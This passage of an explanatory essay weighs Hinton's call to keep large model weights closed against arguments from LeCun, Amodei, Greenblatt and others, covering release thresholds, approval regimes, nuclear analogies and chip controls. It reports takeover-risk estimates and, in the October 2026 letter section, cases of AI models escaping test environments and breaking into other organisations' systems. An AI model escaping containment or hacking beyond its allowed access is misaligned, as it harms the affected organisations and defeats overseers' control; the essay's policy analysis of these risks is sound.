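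LeCun also accuses his opponents of self-interest. On 22 November he wrote on X that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had always exaggerated the dangers to get governments to outlaw open models and to stay in control himself (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Amodei had already denied in July that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban, and called instead for compulsory safety testing and export controls on chips (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). Hinton does want companies to keep the weights of big models to themselves, which is closer to the position LeCun attacks, but he left Google in 2023 and has no model of his own to protect.

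Hinton doesn't trust the companies that would keep the weights either. He told The Diary Of A CEO that their legal duty to seek profit, which he had already raised in 2023, is "not what you want from the people developing this stuff". He wants strong regulation, though he admitted that it works less well if the companies own the politicians. He and LeCun agree that a few firms shouldn't control AI unchecked, but Hinton relies on governments to restrain them and LeCun on competition from models that anyone can copy.

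LeCun's remedy still requires somebody to pay for training a model and then give it away. Meta no longer does this, and according to French Tech Journal, the best open models now come from Chinese laboratories. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared model, each keeping its own data and exchanging only the weights. If that works, open models will depend less on the generosity of a few companies.

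Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, had made a different criticism of nuclear comparisons a week before Hinton's post on X. In her Time article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) accused AI companies of using them selectively. Nuclear regulators control every component of a plant, down to the concrete, because small faults can combine into a disaster. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed nuclear-style licences for AI, yet complained that the EU's much milder AI Act went too far. Khlaaf suspected that the companies made such comparisons to win exclusive licences for a few firms, or to distract from the harm AI was already doing.

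She mainly objected to the claim that AI might cause human extinction, which she considered speculative. Hinton's case against open weights doesn't depend on that claim, since fraud and hacking already happen. But her demand for consistency does apply to him. If trained weights are like fissile material, the companies that hold them should expect to be supervised like nuclear plants, as well as having to keep the weights private.

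### Open weights and safety research

LeCun told Thompson that it is very difficult to judge a system's safety without running and modifying it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has taken this argument furthest, while also accepting that open models could kill people. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that once models can give amateurs significant help with biological weapons, publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

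Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid at 30 million, so each additional 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic like it adds

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000

expected deaths a year. He thinks open models would raise the chance by somewhat more than 0.1%, and he allows for even deadlier outbreaks and for attacks that inspire imitators. The estimate is a guess, as he says himself, and it depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

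Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects outside researchers with full access to the weights to reduce it slightly. He wouldn't campaign for the releases, given the deaths, but he advises people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against them. His view changes for more capable models, such as those that could speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without help.

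This argument is uncomfortable for Hinton because he also worries about an AI takeover. He told The Diary Of A CEO that he talks mainly about that risk, and that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping people out. If open weights reduce the risk of a takeover even slightly, he would have to weigh that benefit against the harm criminals could do with them.

How much open weights reduce the risk is doubtful. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay said that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with versions that had 8 or 32 billion weights. Another commenter expected researchers to move on to somewhat bigger models. If small models are enough for most of this research, developers could publish those and hold back the big ones that Hinton objects to. Greenblatt also concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave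 outside researchers better access to their closed models.

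## The controls Hinton calls for

At the Toronto conference in February 2024, Hinton wanted regulators to concentrate on keeping big models closed. This is the narrowest control he has proposed, and Balakrishnan and McIntyre report it only in paraphrase. To make it enforceable, lawmakers would have to decide which models the rule covers, whom it binds and what counts as releasing a model. In his recorded remarks, Hinton specifies only that the models are "big" or "large".

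### What a ban on release would have to define

Size is the easiest threshold to measure, and lawmakers usually measure it by the number of calculations in a training run. The standard estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Llama-2-70B, the model in the 2023 hackathon, has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

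6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ calculations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, about twelve times as many. Developers of such models have extra duties, but they may still publish the weights. A company knows before training starts whether this kind of limit will apply. But the limit goes out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

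A threshold based on what a model can do would address Hinton's worry more directly, but someone has to set it and test models against it. Testers of an open-weight model would first have to remove its refusals and try training it further on dangerous material, since anyone who downloads the weights can do both. They would also need agreed levels of danger, which don't exist for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would fill that gap with a hazard scale like the one the US Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stricter safeguards for riskier models. The safeguards at the upper levels could include a ban on publishing weights.

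The rule might bind only the original developer, or also the people who post altered copies and the websites that host them. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, cites reports from July that some US officials had considered binding users as well, by banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban might cost the Chinese laboratories some business, but a fraud gang would ignore it. Amodei opposes such bans and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

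The effect of a ban on releasing model weights depends on what counts as release. A ban on publication alone would have allowed Meta to share LLaMA with researchers, the step that led to the 2023 leak. A ban on every transfer of weights would have prevented that sharing, but it would also stop a company from installing a model on a hospital's own computers to keep patient records private. Neither ban covers how companies use the models they keep. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

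### Nuclear war and nuclear material

Hinton's other nuclear comparison leads to a different kind of control. In 2023 he told WNYC that an AI takeover would resemble nuclear war because everybody would lose, which gives even rivals a reason to cooperate. If an AI system that nobody can control would be as bad for the country that built it as for its enemies, each government benefits when its rivals take precautions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals even though they distrusted each other.

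This is a good argument for an international agreement on keeping AI under control. It gives governments much less reason to agree on withholding weights from bad actors, because most of the harm may fall outside the country that released the model. Suppose that publishing a model brings a country 10 units of benefit in sales and influence, and leads to 30 units of crime worldwide, of which 3 fall at home. The numbers are invented, but by its own count the country comes out ahead:

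10 − 3 = 7

If it lost control of an AI system, by contrast, it would suffer along with everyone else.

The two interests are closer in the case Hinton described in Stockholm, where one person releases an engineered virus, because an epidemic could easily reach the country whose laboratory had published the model. Scientists from rival countries have already treated misuse as a common danger. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing among the signatories of statements from meetings in Beijing and Venice. The Venice statement, released in September 2024, warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity (Fortune, 2024). The signatories wanted each country to set up an authority to deal with AI incidents, and eventually an international body as well.

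Nuclear weapons also offer a precedent for cooperation between rivals. Both superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because each had the bomb and neither wanted more countries to get it. That precedent fits AI less well, since companies in one of the two leading powers give away the best open models.

### From refusing a pause to backing a slowdown

Hinton's view on slowing AI down has changed since the Toronto talk, where he explained why he hadn't signed the 2023 pause petition. According to Balakrishnan and McIntyre, he thought a slowdown wasn't feasible because the economic incentives to speed up had become too strong. He asked instead for a "huge effort" to protect the technology from bad actors and to train AI to be more benevolent.

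Three months later he co-authored a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the paper, a co-author called it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before understanding how to make it safe. In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. The statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, as quoted by CyberScoop, are a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The statement targeted superintelligence, so Hinton could sign it and still doubt that a general slowdown would work. By 14 September 2026, however, he had joined calls for a general slowdown, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather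 of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

In November, Hinton himself was less definite than the coverage. He told Kennedy he wasn't convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should keep developing AI because China might otherwise get there first. He asked whether someone should join a company that worries more about safety, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". The phrase "slow it down, fast" is Kennedy's description of Hinton's position.

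He doesn't expect AI development to stop altogether. In the 6 October podcast, as Huxiu summarises it, he said AI was too useful in science, medicine and education for people to reject it, and the economic interests behind it were too strong. So he still holds part of his 2024 view, but no longer treats those interests as a reason to give up on slowing down. He is impatient because companies have begun using AI to improve AI. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he guessed things might be much worse within a year or two.

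### Approval before release

In the same podcast Hinton proposed that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before releasing them, as drug companies do. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) calls this an "FDA-style" system, after the US Food and Drug Administration. According to 凤凰网's Chinese translation, he said a company can't sell a drug until it has convinced the FDA, which costs about a billion dollars, and AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. Huxiu reports that the idea had come up at a private briefing for US senators he had just attended. The briefing left him slightly more optimistic, although he pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

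Requiring approval could stop some big models from being released without banning the release of all of them. A regulator might let a company offer a model over the internet, where the company can watch for misuse, but refuse permission to publish the weights. The standard for publishing weights would have to be stricter, because regulators can't take back a file that people have downloaded the way they can withdraw a medicine found to have dangerous side effects.

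If AI companies had to spend a billion dollars on approval, which Hinton didn't propose, the total cost of a model that took $100 million to train would rise elevenfold, and the cost of a $1 billion model would double. A company that charges for every use could pass this on to its customers, but one that gives its weights away would find it harder to earn the money back, because other firms can run the same model and undercut its prices. An expensive approval process might therefore end most open releases of big models even if regulators never refused one. It would also shut out smaller firms, as critics of such licences fear.

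### The letter of October 2026

Hinton's most recent joint appeal is *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), released on 13 October with 420 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio. It followed several cases in which AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories want companies to adopt much stronger containment at once, starting by denying internet access to models that can hack.

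They also ask for an international body to set standards for alignment, meaning methods of making models behave as intended, and for forms of containment that allow a model some access to the internet. The body would also record containment failures. Companies would have to report these failures, which would eventually become public.

Some coverage made the call sound stronger than it was. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) describes the proposed body as a regulator, and the Reuters headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes it as enforcing standards. The signatories don't ask for any power to license models, punish companies or block a release. They also don't mention open weights, approval before release or slowing down. They focus on loss of control, an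 issue on which Hinton expects even rivals to cooperate. Reuters counts signatories from 34 countries.

Their advice has a consequence for open weights that they don't spell out. A developer can keep its own copy of a hacking-capable model off the internet but can't control the copies other people download, so anyone who takes the advice seriously should be reluctant to publish such a model. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warns that making containment robust will probably take years, and that more models may escape in the meantime unless developers deliberately slow down.

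Riehl reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has recently suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the release of models as well as their testing. This goes further than the letter, and such a board could in principle decide whether developers may release open weights.

### Enforcing a ban

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, compares what a site's records say it should hold with what is actually there:

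missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships out 15 kg and has 97 kg left. Inspectors would expect 105 kg, so 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the agency thinks a country needs for a first bomb. The same calculation is useless for model weights, because someone could copy them a thousand times and nothing would be missing from the developer's stock.

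Violations of a ban on publishing weights would be easier to detect than violations of a nuclear treaty, because nobody can offer a model to the whole world in secret, the way a country can enrich uranium in a hidden plant. Inspectors would know about most violations within hours, but by then people would have copies, and the developer might be in a country that had never agreed to the ban.

Hinton's statement that it was already too late applies only to models people can already download. Developers must decide whether to release each stronger model, so a ban could still delay the spread of new abilities. Even a few months' delay would give defenders time to repair their systems.

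The length of the delay would depend mainly on China. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is helping it close the gap with the United States. Chinese laboratories also make the best open models, so a ban that applied only to Western companies would leave the most capable free models available. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and without Chinese cooperation a Western ban would be unlikely to cause a delay much longer than that.

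American law doesn't yet provide even the Western half of these controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Hinton wants. If the final law counted publishing weights as release, it would cover American developers who do so, but Congress can't require a company in Beijing to ask permission. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to China's account, reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), both countries should keep AI "always under human control". This again reflects their shared interest in avoiding a takeover, but it doesn't commit China to withholding any weights.

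Governments could also control the computer chips that run the models, rather than the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because, like uranium, they are physical objects that a government can count. At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,400 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 8 billion weights needs only about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Chip controls would therefore work best on the big models, which are the ones Hinton objects to.

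Stuart Russell has suggested making chips with a security lock that nobody can remove, according to Daily Baltic. The lock would have to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. If it blocked a list of banned files, a user could evade it by changing a few weights to make a file that isn't on the list. If it allowed only approved models, it would stop criminals, but also universities that had trained their own models. Chips that companies have already sold don't have the lock.
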